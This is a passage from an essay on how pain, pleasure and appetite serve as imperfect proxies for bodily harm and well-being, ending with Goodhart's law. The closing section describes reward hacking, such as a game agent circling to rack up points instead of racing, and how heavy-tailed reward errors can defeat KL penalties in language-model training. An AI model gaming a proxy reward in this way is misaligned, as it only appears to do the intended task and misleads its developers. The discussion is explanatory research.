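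Animals also learn to dislike foods that have made them ill. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Some of the rats then became sick, and others received an electric shock. The sick rats later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. What the rats learned to avoid therefore depended on the kind of harm as well as on what had come before it. Later work showed that rats could connect a taste with a sickness that began hours afterwards.

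Psychologists have confirmed this learning in many species, and its errors are well known. Ilene Bernstein gave children with cancer an unusual ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that upset their stomachs. Weeks later they were much less likely to choose that flavour than children who had eaten it without such treatment. The ice cream was harmless, but outside a hospital, an unfamiliar food is often the cause of the nausea that follows it. As with Descartes's patient, a good rule gave a bad result because the cause was unusual.

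It is uncertain whether people can also sense a lack of particular vitamins and minerals. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Paul Rozin and Fred Provenza showing that animals change their diets to correct specific deficiencies. But people have had scurvy at sea without knowing what they lacked.

### Wounds without pain and pain without wounds

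Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist with the US Army in the Second World War, questioned 215 seriously wounded soldiers at hospitals near the front in Italy. In *Pain in Men Wounded in Battle* (1946), he reported that about a third had no pain and another quarter had only slight pain. About three quarters declined pain relief when he offered it, although they had had no morphine for hours. The same men could still feel pain, since they complained as much as anyone when a medic bungled an injection.

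Ten years later Beecher compared soldiers with civilians recovering from surgery, and found that 83% of the civilians wanted a narcotic, compared with 32% of the soldiers. He thought this was because the wound meant going home to a soldier but the start of his troubles to a civilian. Aydede (2023), in *Pain and Pleasure*, distinguishes the immediate unpleasantness of pain from the dread that its meaning can add, as when it means a cancer has returned. Someone who asks for morphine may want relief from both, so Beecher's comparison shows that requests for relief are a poor measure of injury, but it is weaker evidence about immediate unpleasantness. The two groups also differed in age, in the kind of wound and in what they thought it was proper to complain about.

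Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall, with Hugh Ty, later found something similar in peacetime. They asked 138 alert patients at an emergency clinic about the moment of injury, and 37% said they had felt no pain then. Most of that group felt pain within an hour. The delay is a miss by Locke's standard, since the pain comes after the damage, but it may still be useful. Severe pain could slow down someone who has just broken an arm in a rockfall and needs to get away, and pain an hour later still makes him rest the arm.

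Scans let researchers examine the spine without relying on how it feels. In 2015 Waleed Brinjikji and colleagues pooled 33 studies that had scanned 3,110 people without back pain. Discs had degenerated in 37% of 20-year-olds and 96% of 80-year-olds, and the share with bulging discs rose from 30% to 84% between those ages. But in a second review, the same team found that among adults up to 50, the odds of having a protruding disc were more than two and a half times as high in people with back pain as in people without it. So back pain is related to the state of the discs, but too weakly to show what is wrong with a particular back.

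These painless discs may not be cases where pain failed to signal harm. Brinjikji and colleagues consider many of them part of normal ageing. If a bulging disc never causes any trouble, there was no harm for pain to signal, and the scan result is a false alarm.

Chronic pain is the largest source of possible false alarms. In a 2023 government survey, about 24% of American adults reported being in pain on most days or every day for three months. Many of them have arthritis or another disease that continues to damage the body, so the 24% figure is not a count of false alarms. Aydede lists three kinds of pain, any of which can be chronic. Nociceptive pain comes from nerves that detect actual or threatened damage. Neuropathic pain comes from injury or disease in the nervous system. In nociplastic pain, the system that processes pain has become oversensitive, though doctors find no clear sign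 of damaged tissue or nerves. Fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain and fatigue, is the usual example.

Nobody knows what share of chronic pain is of the last kind, partly because doctors diagnose it by ruling out other causes. The standard definition of pain, as Aydede quotes it, allows for such cases because it covers unpleasant experiences that resemble those associated with actual or potential tissue damage, as well as those that are associated with it. A woman with fibromyalgia isn't mistaken about being in pain, and her pain is a false alarm only if we take it as a sign of damage to her muscles.

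The smoke detector principle does not easily explain pain that lasts for years and keeps someone in bed. A false alarm about a lion is over in minutes, so $C$ is small. For years of disabling pain, $C$ is large, and the principle then implies a higher threshold for triggering pain. In most of these cases, a damaged or oversensitive mechanism is the more likely explanation.

### Harms that cause no feeling

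Some harms cause no warning sensation. The World Health Organization estimates that over 40% of adults with high blood pressure don't know they have it. X-rays cause no sensation at the doses that raise the risk of cancer. At high altitude, pilots who run short of oxygen may feel fine, even cheerful, because the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide building up in the blood. On the ground, carbon dioxide usually builds up when oxygen runs short, so it is a good proxy. In thin air, pilots still breathe out carbon dioxide, so it doesn't build up even when they are short of oxygen.

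Even heart attacks can go unnoticed. In 2015 Evrim Turkbey and colleagues scanned the hearts of 1,840 Americans aged 54 to 93 who had shown no sign of heart disease ten years earlier. They found scars in 146 people, and doctors had missed 114 of these cases. Some of the 114 people may have felt something and blamed indigestion. The study also left out people who had heart disease at the start or died before the scan, so its figures don't establish what share of all heart attacks are silent.

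### Appetite and ultra-processed food

The most direct experiments on a changed environment concern food. Ultra-processed foods, such as most packaged snacks and mass-produced bread, are industrial products made from cheap extracts and additives. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, kept 20 adults in a hospital ward for four weeks and gave each of them two weeks of ultra-processed food and two weeks of unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers offered about twice as much food as people needed, matched the two menus for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and told everyone to eat as much or as little as they liked. People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while they lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet.

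Participants didn't rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. The ratings for the two diets differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.1, so the trial could have missed a modest preference. Ratings of hunger and fullness didn't differ significantly either, but Hall and colleagues had adjusted them for the amount eaten, so they don't show that people felt equally full after eating more. When people stopped eating is better evidence, because they could end each meal when they chose, and they ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet.

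The same trial also contains evidence that appetite tracks calories. Brunstrom and colleagues reanalyzed the solid food in its 1,680 meals. The ultra-processed food had 1.96 calories per gram and the unprocessed food 1.08, a difference of 81%. But without being told to, people ate 57% more of the unprocessed food by weight, so they took in only 15% more calories from the ultra-processed food. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, another analysis of the trial, also reports that people are sensitive to the calories in rich meals.

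Brunstrom and colleagues go further and credit people with "nutritional intelligence". On the unprocessed diet, over half the food by weight was low in calories, mostly fruit and vegetables, and they suggest that people gave up some calories to get vitamins and minerals. This is possible, but they proposed this explanation after the trial, and people ate 99% of the blueberries and only 25% of the side salad. A liking for sweet things would explain that difference equally well.

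Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, doubt that the effect lasts. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories a day, and they calculate that the gap would have closed within another two weeks. Their calculation assumes that the two-week trend would continue at the same rate for two more weeks. It also assumes that intake on the unprocessed diet would stay constant, although it was falling by about 8 calories a day, which could be due to chance. If both trends continued, the gap would take about three weeks to close rather than two. In the second week of each diet, the gap was still 459 calories.

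Longer and larger trials have found smaller effects. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, randomised 55 overweight adults in England and delivered each diet to their homes for eight weeks. Both menus followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. Before the trial they got two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, so even the ultra-processed menu was probably an improvement on their usual meals. The order of the diets affected the results. Ten people dropped out while eating minimally processed food and none while eating ultra-processed food. Participants also rated the minimally processed food lower for flavour.

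*Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) summarises two other trials that are often cited as replications. In one, nine overweight Japanese men ate 814 more calories a day during a week of ultra-processed food than during a week without it, but the ultra-processed diet also had about 15 grams less fibre a day. In the other, 43 men in Copenhagen spent three weeks on each diet and weighed more after the ultra-processed one. However, the researchers had assigned them either adequate or excess calories, so the trial didn't test when their appetite would have stopped them.

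*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* matched its diets the most carefully. In this trial, 27 people aged 18 to 25 ate fixed amounts on each diet for two weeks and then went to an unlimited buffet. According to SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat*, the researchers matched the diets on 22 characteristics and found no overall difference in how much people ate at the buffet. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but with so few people in each age group, this could easily be chance.

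Hall has since run a second trial, in which people ate each of four diets for a week, to find out which features of the food matter. In slides titled *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024), he gave interim results for 18 of the planned 36 people. Daily intake differed by up to 1,000 calories between diets, but people's ratings of the meals' pleasantness and of their own appetite again did not differ significantly. DecenTrialz's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists the trial as completed, but these figures are provisional.

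Nutritionists disagree about what these trials show. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* finds that they converge on higher intake and weight, while Rutigliani and colleagues think they don't establish that processing causes obesity. They object that the trials were small or short, that many people dropped out of the trials run outside hospitals, and that most of the diets were more extreme than what people normally eat. They add that the diets in some trials differed in more than processing, for example in texture and fibre. They are right about this last point, and *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* suggests that speed of eating makes a difference even when all the food is ultra-processed. But the exact cause doesn't matter much to whether appetite is a good guide. If people eat several hundred extra calories because the food is soft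 or dense, and feel nothing that would make them stop, their appetite has still failed to register the surplus.

Protein seems to limit overeating. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 young adults ate equally tasty ultra-processed diets for 54 hours at a time. They ate 196 fewer calories a day on the higher-protein diet, but still took in 18% more energy than they used, compared with 32% more on the lower-protein diet.

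Such a surplus may once have been good for people. When food was uncertain, an extra meal did little harm and starvation could be fatal, so by Nesse's formula an appetite that erred towards eating too much was probably set about right. That appetite now does harm because famine no longer follows.

### Locke's claim and a longer list of harms

No single error rate covers all of this. How well a feeling tracks the state of the body depends on the kind of signal and on the circumstances, roughly as follows:

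| Signal and circumstances | How well it tracks | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Pain from heat, pressure or a cut, with healthy nerves | Well | A delay in emergencies |
| Salt appetite and thirst during a shortage | Well | False alarms in some illnesses, such as heart failure |
| Nausea after a new food | Fairly well | Blaming the wrong food |
| Hunger and fullness with unprocessed food | Fairly well | Small errors in either direction |
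| Hunger and fullness with dense, soft, plentiful food | Partly | Missing a surplus |
| Back pain as a sign of damaged discs | Weakly | Both false alarms and misses |
| Pain that persists after an injury has healed | Badly | False alarms |
| Any feeling, for slow internal disease or radiation | Hardly at all until late | Misses |

Locke's examples of light, heat and cold belong in the first row, where his claim that pain accompanies harm is strongest. A fairer test is the World Health Organization's list of the ten leading causes of death for 2019: heart disease, stroke, chronic lung disease, chest infections, conditions of newborn babies, lung cancer, dementia, diarrhoea, diabetes and kidney disease. Chest infections and diarrhoea usually make people feel ill early on. Most of the others develop for years with little or no pain, and newborn babies can't act on a warning.

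This list is biased against Locke, though, because people avoid harms that hurt at once. Burns would probably kill many more of us if they didn't hurt. A fair count would include every hot pan that someone let go of in time, but nobody records those. Locke's claim holds for sudden damage to the outside of the body from hazards that people have long faced. Tobacco, which he thought could be good for the health, is a newer hazard and does its damage slowly. Its smoke stings a beginner's throat for a few weeks, but the tumour that may follow thirty years later often causes no pain until it has spread.

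## Is pleasure part of well-being or only a sign of it?

A pain can be a poor guide to the state of the body and still be bad for the person who feels it. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors withheld morphine from patients with severe abdominal pain until they had made a diagnosis, because the location of the pain helped them to recognise appendicitis. The English surgeon Zachary Cope, whose 1921 textbook taught this rule, admitted that it looked cruel. He treated the pain both as evidence and as something bad, and thought the evidence was worth the suffering. (Later trials found that early pain relief rarely spoils the diagnosis.)

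A doctor could make two opposite mistakes here. He could give the morphine and send the patient home because she felt better, which would treat a mere sign as the good itself, since he could learn nothing about her appendix from her comfort. Or he could diagnose appendicitis and schedule the operation but withhold the morphine on the grounds that pain only indicates inflammation, dismissing as a mere sign something that is bad in itself. The first mistake becomes obvious when the appendix bursts, but the second is easier to overlook because the patient may recover just as well after a night of needless agony.

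### Malebranche on jam and partridge

Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and philosopher of Locke's generation, wrote in *The Search after Truth* (IV.10) that pleasure is always a good and pain always an evil, but that enjoying a pleasure is not always to our advantage, and suffering a pain sometimes is. Solère (1995), in *Tout plaisir rend-il heureux?*, describes the quarrel that followed, in which three men argued about the pleasure of eating jam or partridge.

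Malebranche held that every pleasure really makes us happy while we feel it and to the extent that we feel it. He was attacking the Stoics, who taught that pain is no evil, and he thought nobody would believe them. But he wanted to discourage sensual pleasure because he thought it led to punishment in the next life. He advised giving up a small pleasure now for a greater one later.

The distinction doesn't depend on an afterlife. Locke's drinker may lose more to the headache than he gains from the wine, but by Malebranche's standard the pleasure of the wine was still good. Malebranche also thought God uses pleasure as a signal, so that we can quickly feel which things suit our bodies without studying the physics of every meal. The pleasure of the partridge can therefore be a sign that it is nourishing, a motive to eat it and a good in itself, even when the diner would be better off not eating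 it.

The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that Malebranche's statement was "not the language of Calvary". He thought Malebranche had replaced the love of God with a calculation of pleasures. Solère notes that Epicurus had written almost the same sentence as Malebranche. Pierre Bayle defended Malebranche by distinguishing two kinds of cause. He argued that God is our happiness in the sense that God produces it, but pleasure is what happiness consists in.

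Arnauld and Malebranche agreed about the consequences of forbidden pleasures but disagreed about whether the pleasures themselves make a person happy. Augustine, whom both men revered, had held that only joy in God does, which implies that a glutton merely seems happy. On Malebranche's view, the glutton really is happy, though the happiness is brief and has bad consequences.

### The argument from function

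Someone might think that biology settles this dispute in Arnauld's favour. The argument is short:

1. Pleasure evolved to indicate things that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. So pleasure is only a sign of something good and is not good in itself.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that nothing that evolved to indicate something else can be good in itself, and there is little reason to believe that. A town may hang a church bell to tell people the time, and people may come to love the sound for its own sake. We know that a smoke alarm's noise is only a sign because a flashing light would do just as well and nobody would miss the noise, not because of what the manufacturer intended.

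The missing premise, or a slightly broader one that excludes anything that evolved because it was useful, would also exclude most other candidates for what makes up well-being. Friendship may have spread because friends helped one another through shortages, and curiosity because it helped people find food. If a useful origin disqualified them, we would have little left to value except reproductive success, and few people think a man's life goes better whenever a clinic uses his donated sperm. The same reasoning would imply that agony isn't bad, since pain also evolved because it was useful.

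Attributing pleasure and pain to a wise maker instead of natural selection doesn't settle whether pleasure is part of well-being. Locke held that pain serves to warn us and also defined good and evil by pleasure and pain, and these claims are consistent. If we know a feeling's function, we can work out what the feeling is supposed to be evidence of, and therefore when that evidence is faulty. For example, if happiness mostly reflects how well someone is doing compared with a moving standard, it is poor evidence of how much she has, but being happy may still make her better off.

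### Debunking the belief that pleasure is good

A better evolutionary argument would undermine our reasons for thinking that pleasure is good, without showing that pleasure is worthless. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has shaped our value judgements so heavily that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched any facts about value that are independent of our attitudes. Guy Kahane later pointed out that hedonists are especially vulnerable to this kind of argument, since few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad.

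The argument can be put in terms of evidence. Let $G$ be the claim that pleasure is good in itself, and let $B$ be the fact that we find this obvious. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G\mid B)}{P(\text{not }G\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid G)}{P(B\mid \text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}$$

If selection would have made pleasure seem obviously good to us whether or not it was good, then the two probabilities of $B$ are equal and their ratio is 1. Someone who began at even odds should stay there, however obviously good pleasure seems.

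This doesn't show that pleasure isn't good, and it doesn't favor friendship or achievement over pleasure, because selection also explains why we care about those. It also isn't a problem for a desire theorist who thinks that our attitudes make things good for us, because she doesn't need our attitudes to happen to match independent facts about what is good.

Hedonists reply that we don't rely on an inherited opinion about pain. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, and separately Neil Sinhababu, have defended versions of the view that we learn pleasure's goodness or pain's badness from the experience itself. Someone with a kidney stone doesn't need to consult her instincts to find out whether the pain is bad. If she is directly acquainted with its badness, that badness would not have seemed obvious to her had it been absent, so the ratio is greater than 1. A hedonist can add that we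 didn't need to evolve a belief about value here, because pain makes us withdraw whether or not we also think it is bad.

The critic can answer that we experience only how the pain feels and how much we want it to stop. The judgement that it is bad goes beyond this, and a creature with a strong enough instinct would make it just as confidently about a neutral sensation. The hedonists' reply is still persuasive when the example is agony, because it is hard to describe a state that feels exactly like agony but isn't bad for the person in it.

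It is much less persuasive as a defence of hedonism as a whole. Hedonists claim that *only* pleasure is good in itself. Acquaintance with a pleasure can't establish this, because a person can't learn from how something feels whether there are goods she doesn't feel.

### Why take a painkiller?

Suppose a woman with a rotten tooth takes codeine the night before she sees the dentist. The codeine doesn't heal the tooth, but she plainly has a good reason to take it. Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, distinguishes three things that are bad for someone in her position: the damage to the tooth, the anxiety or anger that the pain causes, and the unpleasantness of the pain, which is bad independently of the other two.

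The third is a problem for philosophers such as Bain, Brian Cutter and Michael Tye, who think pain is essentially a kind of report. On their view, called evaluativism, a pain in the tooth is an experience that represents damage there, and it is unpleasant because it also represents the damage as bad for the person. Jacobson (2013), in *Killing the messenger*, objects that on this theory, taking a painkiller without treating the tooth is like killing a messenger for bringing bad news, because it stops the report but leaves the damage that the report represents as bad.

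Her objection is hard to dismiss because bad news usually isn't bad in itself. When a doctor correctly tells a man that he is seriously ill, the illness is bad for him and his distress may be too, but merely having a true belief about his illness doesn't seem to make his life worse.

Cutter and Tye answer that the unpleasantness of an experience is bad for us because we want the experience to stop, and want this for its own sake. Other things we want to be without can be bad for us for the same reason. They think healthy minds naturally form such desires because the desires helped our ancestors avoid injury.

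Bain thinks this is a possible defence but not the best one. He imagines a man, Coolman, who is in intensely unpleasant pain but has no desire for the unpleasantness to end. If pain were bad only because the sufferer wants the unpleasantness to end, Coolman's pain would not be bad for him in itself. Babies are a more realistic example, because they may be unable to form desires about their own experiences. Few people would conclude that a baby's pain isn't bad for the baby.

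Bain's preferred answer is that perceiving damage as bad for oneself is itself bad, although merely believing it is bad is not. Seeing a red cube involves an experience that merely judging that one is there does not, even though both represent the same fact. Similarly, a person in pain seems to perceive the badness of the damage directly, not just to know about it. Anyone who explains experience in terms of what it represents has to account for this difference between seeing and judging, so he thinks evaluativists have no special problem with pain.

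This reply shows that evaluativism is consistent with pain being bad, but it doesn't explain why pain is bad. Bain concedes this and adds that explanations of value have to stop somewhere. Comparing pain to sight is also risky. If seeing differs from judging in some way other than what the two represent, then that extra feature, rather than the representation of damage, may be what makes pain bad.

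Jacobson, Murat Aydede and Matthew Fulkerson explain unpleasantness by a desire that the *damage* not exist, and they could say that unpleasantness is bad because this desire is frustrated. But this explanation also has a problem. When a nerve disorder causes intense pain in a healthy foot, the person's desire that her foot be undamaged is satisfied, yet her pain is just as bad. The three philosophers could reply that the desire only has to *seem* frustrated. But Bain describes a woman who badly wants not to be looking at unequal lines, and who is looking at an optical illusion that makes equal lines appear unequal. She knows about the illusion and may not mind it. So wanting something not to be the case when it appears to be the case need not be bad for anyone.

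### Pain as a command

Colin Klein and Manolo Martínez think pain is more like a command than a report. On their view, pain in a sprained ankle is a command to protect the ankle, much as hunger is a command to eat. This seems to make taking the painkiller even more puzzling, since the ankle still needs protection after the pill has removed the command.

Klein, in *Pain vs Suffering*, replies that pain and suffering are separate states. Pain motivates us to protect the body, and suffering motivates us to get rid of the pain. He argues that someone who shifts in her chair because of a slight pain does what the pain commands without suffering, and that people can be painfully lonely without pain in any part of the body. On his account, suffering gives us the reason to take morphine. He recognises that this motive can be dangerous, since morphine may let someone with an injured ankle go on exercising.

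In his 2017 review of Klein's *What the Body Commands*, Bain doubts that the pain in the chair is free of unpleasantness and suggests that it is just very mildly unpleasant. He also questions Klein's tentative proposal that suffering is another command, one that we give ourselves to stop the pain. Even if it explains why we reach for the pill, it doesn't explain why we have reason to obey. A command is not bad in itself, as Klein insists about the first command, pain, so it is unclear why adding a second should produce something bad.

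Martínez, in *Pain as Reasons*, offers a simpler explanation. He compares pain to the orders of a benevolent dictator, which we have little choice but to heed and which are usually good advice. But some pains are spam, as in his example of Iris, a student with a toothache late at night who has already arranged to see a dentist and can do nothing more about the tooth until morning. The pain keeps commanding her to deal with the cavity now, which interferes with her studying and sleep.

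He models this interference by giving each of Iris's desires and pains a weight and a ranking of the ways things could go. Her overall plan is the ranking that conflicts least with the individual ones, where each conflict counts by the weight of the desire or pain it overrides. Suppose, with invented weights, that treating the tooth now is above studying in the toothache's ranking (0.6) and below it in the ranking for her plan to study (0.3). Putting treatment first gives a conflict of 0.3, and putting studying first gives a conflict of 0.6, so treatment comes first, although no dentist is available. If codeine cuts the toothache's weight to 0.1, putting studying first gives a conflict of only 0.1, and Iris can get on with her work.

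Martínez doubts that pain is bad in itself. He thinks we have reason to silence useless pains, just as doctors have reason to switch off a computer that keeps showing irrelevant warnings, but that we have no such reason to silence pains that guide us well. His account fits the false alarms of phantom limbs and damaged nerves well. Klein's essay *Imperativism* similarly describes a phantom pain as a command to protect a hand that isn't there. Klein compares it to impossible orders in army training, which people feel driven to obey even when they know they can't.

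Bain has a good objection to the view that pain is bad because it interferes with what we want to do. A contented old man named Stan, who is about to die painlessly, is walking on a beach and waiting for the last moment of the sunset. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone and misses the moment because he is distracted by a brief, intense pain, though he isn't injured. In the other, a rustle in the bushes distracts him for just as long and he misses it too. The pain and the noise interfere equally with what he wanted to do, and neither upsets him afterwards. Most people would still say that the version with the pain is slightly worse for him.

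A defender of Martínez could deny that an intense pain and a rustle would ever be equally intrusive. But he would have to say that the whole difference lies in some hidden interference with Stan's plans, and this is not what people under torture seem to mind about pain. In practice, Bain and Martínez disagree less than it seems, since both would advise someone with a broken ankle not to take a pill that would tempt her to walk on it. Bain would say that the pain is bad but its protection is worth more, while Martínez would say that she has no reason to want the pain gone as long as it protects her.

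### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised a test of the claim that pleasant experience is enough for a good life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone floating in its tank, with electrodes attached to her brain, would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing she was in the machine. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to feel as if we do and are.

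According to this argument against hedonism about well-being, life in the machine could contain at least as much pleasure as life outside it but would be worse for the person. If so, something other than pleasure matters to how well her life goes. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that pleasure is merely a sign of the good, because someone can refuse the machine and still think that its pleasures would be worth something.

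Refusing to plug in is also uncertain evidence for the second premise. Some people would refuse because they have children to look after, a reason unrelated to their own well-being. Others don't trust the machine to work. And people often prefer the situation they are already in, which psychologists call status quo bias.

Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, because of a mistake, and could either stay or return to reality. The students received different information about their real lives:

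| What the student would find outside | Share who chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| No information | 46% |
| Life as a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

About half of the people in the first and third groups stayed, whereas nearly all should have left if people cared about reality above all. This suggests that status quo bias explains some of the refusals in Nozick's version. But in this experiment the bias favoured staying in the machine, and the other half still gave up a familiar life for a real one. Some of them were probably curious or hoped for something better, so the experiment is not clear evidence that they valued reality for its own sake. The groups were also small.

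In 2014 Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. When he gave people a version of Nozick's question, 84% refused the machine. He then asked others what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his best experiences in the machine. Told to consider only the stranger's interests, 55% chose the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that the form of the device also affects people's answers. About three in ten accepted the machine, but just over half accepted a pill with comparable effects.

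These results weaken any case against hedonism that rests on the claim that nearly everyone would refuse. But they don't establish hedonism, because a sizeable minority still preferred reality for the stranger, and a majority can be wrong about what is good for someone.

Hedonists can also explain why we care about reality. People who care about having real friends and real food usually get more pleasure than people who settle for the appearance, so we learn to want the real thing even when it brings no extra pleasure. This is another debunking argument, and hedonists have to explain why it doesn't also debunk the goodness of pleasure. They can appeal again to acquaintance, because we feel pleasure and don't feel contact with reality. But Nozick designed the experience machine so that the person inside would feel no loss. Hedonists and their opponents both expect her to feel none, so the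 absence of that feeling can't show that she has lost nothing.

### Phantom pains and pleasant deceptions

Several positions fall between hedonism and the view that pleasure is only a sign. The philosopher Shelly Kagan described a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children cared only about his money, and his partner was stealing from the firm. He never found out, so the deception did not reduce his pleasure.

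On an objective-list theory that includes pleasure, his contentment was good for him, but he lacked love and respect, which are also on the list. His life went worse than it felt, though better than if he had been equally deceived and miserable. A phantom pain is simply bad on such a theory if the theory lists pain as bad.

In work after his 1992 paper on welfare, Sumner argued that happiness is necessary for well-being but not sufficient. The happiness must also be authentic, meaning that the person is informed about her life and her satisfaction reflects her own values. The businessman fails this test, since he would presumably have judged his life differently if he had known the truth. A woman with phantom pain usually passes it, since she may know that her hand is gone and still mind the pain.

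Fred Feldman, who defends a form of hedonism, suggested adjusting the value of a pleasure according to whether what the person is pleased about is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the businessman takes 10 units of pleasure in his family's love, and that pleasure in a falsehood counts for a tenth as much, so he gets 1 unit of well-being. A neighbour who takes 4 units of pleasure in the love of a family that really does love him gets 4 units of well-being, and is better off. If someone enjoys the sweet taste of a calorie-free drink, her pleasure is in something real, and only her pleasure in being nourished would lose value.

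Others have proposed that well-being consists in enjoying things that are worth enjoying. Derek Parfit suggested something like this in 1984, and Kagan has explored it since. On this view, neither enjoyment nor a worthwhile thing does us much good without the other. The businessman's enjoyment did him little or no good because the love he enjoyed didn't exist. A person who had real love but took no pleasure in it would also be missing something.

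The positions compare as follows:

| View of well-being | The deceived businessman | A phantom pain |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Did as well as he felt | As bad as the same pain from a wound |
| Desire theory | Did worse, because he wanted real love | Bad if the person wants it to stop |
| Objective list including pleasure | Gained the pleasure but lacked other goods | Bad |
| Authentic happiness | Happy, but not in the way that counts fully | Bad, since she minds it with full knowledge |
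| Truth-adjusted pleasure | Gained only a little | Bad, because she really has the feeling she dislikes |
| Enjoying what is worth enjoying | Gained little or nothing | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the theory also needs an account of what is bad for us. The obvious one is that suffering is bad for us when it is about something worth suffering about. But there is no injury in a phantom hand, so phantom pain would not be bad for the person who feels it, just as the businessman's enjoyment was not good for him. This is very hard to believe about an amputee who can't sleep. A supporter of the theory could say that pain is bad regardless of what it is about, while pleasure is good only when its object is real and worthwhile. He would then have to explain why the doctor's morphine removes a genuine evil if the businessman's contentment gave him no genuine good.

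## Why does a good proxy fail when it is maximised?

Even if pleasure is good in itself, people and other animals also use it as a proxy, as when they treat sweetness as a sign of energy. A proxy can track its target well in ordinary cases and still mislead us when we look for the case that scores highest on it. This is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording in a 1997 article on the auditing of universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a high rejection rate is a reasonable sign of a good university until universities start trying to raise it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

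OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. The score correctly counted the targets the agent had hit, and the agent didn't tamper with it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

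### Picking the highest score

A proxy can disappoint us even when nobody is exploiting it. Let an option's score be

$$P = U + E$$

where $U$ is its target value and $E$ is an error. Suppose $U$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between $P$ and $U$ is then about 0.71, which is high for most practical purposes. But an option that scores 4 has an expected target value of only 2. The two parts have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the score. In general,

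$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid P=p]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,p$$

On average, the target value is half a unit below the score at a score of 1 and 2 units below it at a score of 4. Choosing the option with the highest score is still sensible. With 1,000 options, the top scorer has an average score of about 4.6 and an average target value of about 2.3. Choosing by the target itself would give an average of 3.2, and choosing at random would give 0. Goodhart's law is therefore too strong for this case, because the expected target value keeps rising with the score even though high scores overstate it.

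The result changes if the error occasionally takes extreme values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, whose chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the chance of an error above $x$ falls only as $1/x^3$ when $x$ is large. A very high score could then come from an excellent target value or a huge error, but the huge error is far more likely. Selecting for higher scores therefore eventually does hardly better than choosing at random. Options that score above 30 have an average target value of about 0.1, and those above 300 average about 0.01.

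Kwa and colleagues are mainly interested in what this does to a common safeguard. When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new policy $\pi$ with the original $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

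The divergence is 0 when the policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy makes rare answers common. If rewards have the $1/x^3$ tail, the original model gives an answer with a reward above 1,000 about once in a billion times. A new policy that gives such an answer once in a hundred times raises its average reward by about 10, at a divergence of only about 0.15. A policy that gets a reward of a million once in 100,000 times makes the same gain at a divergence of about 0.0003. If rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50. So under heavy tails, a policy can earn a very large reward while staying very close to the original and being no more useful.

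This probably isn't what goes wrong with current reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, and the scores looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The best string scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the original model was very unlikely to produce it. Using it in one of every hundred answers would therefore raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a divergence from the original model of about 13.

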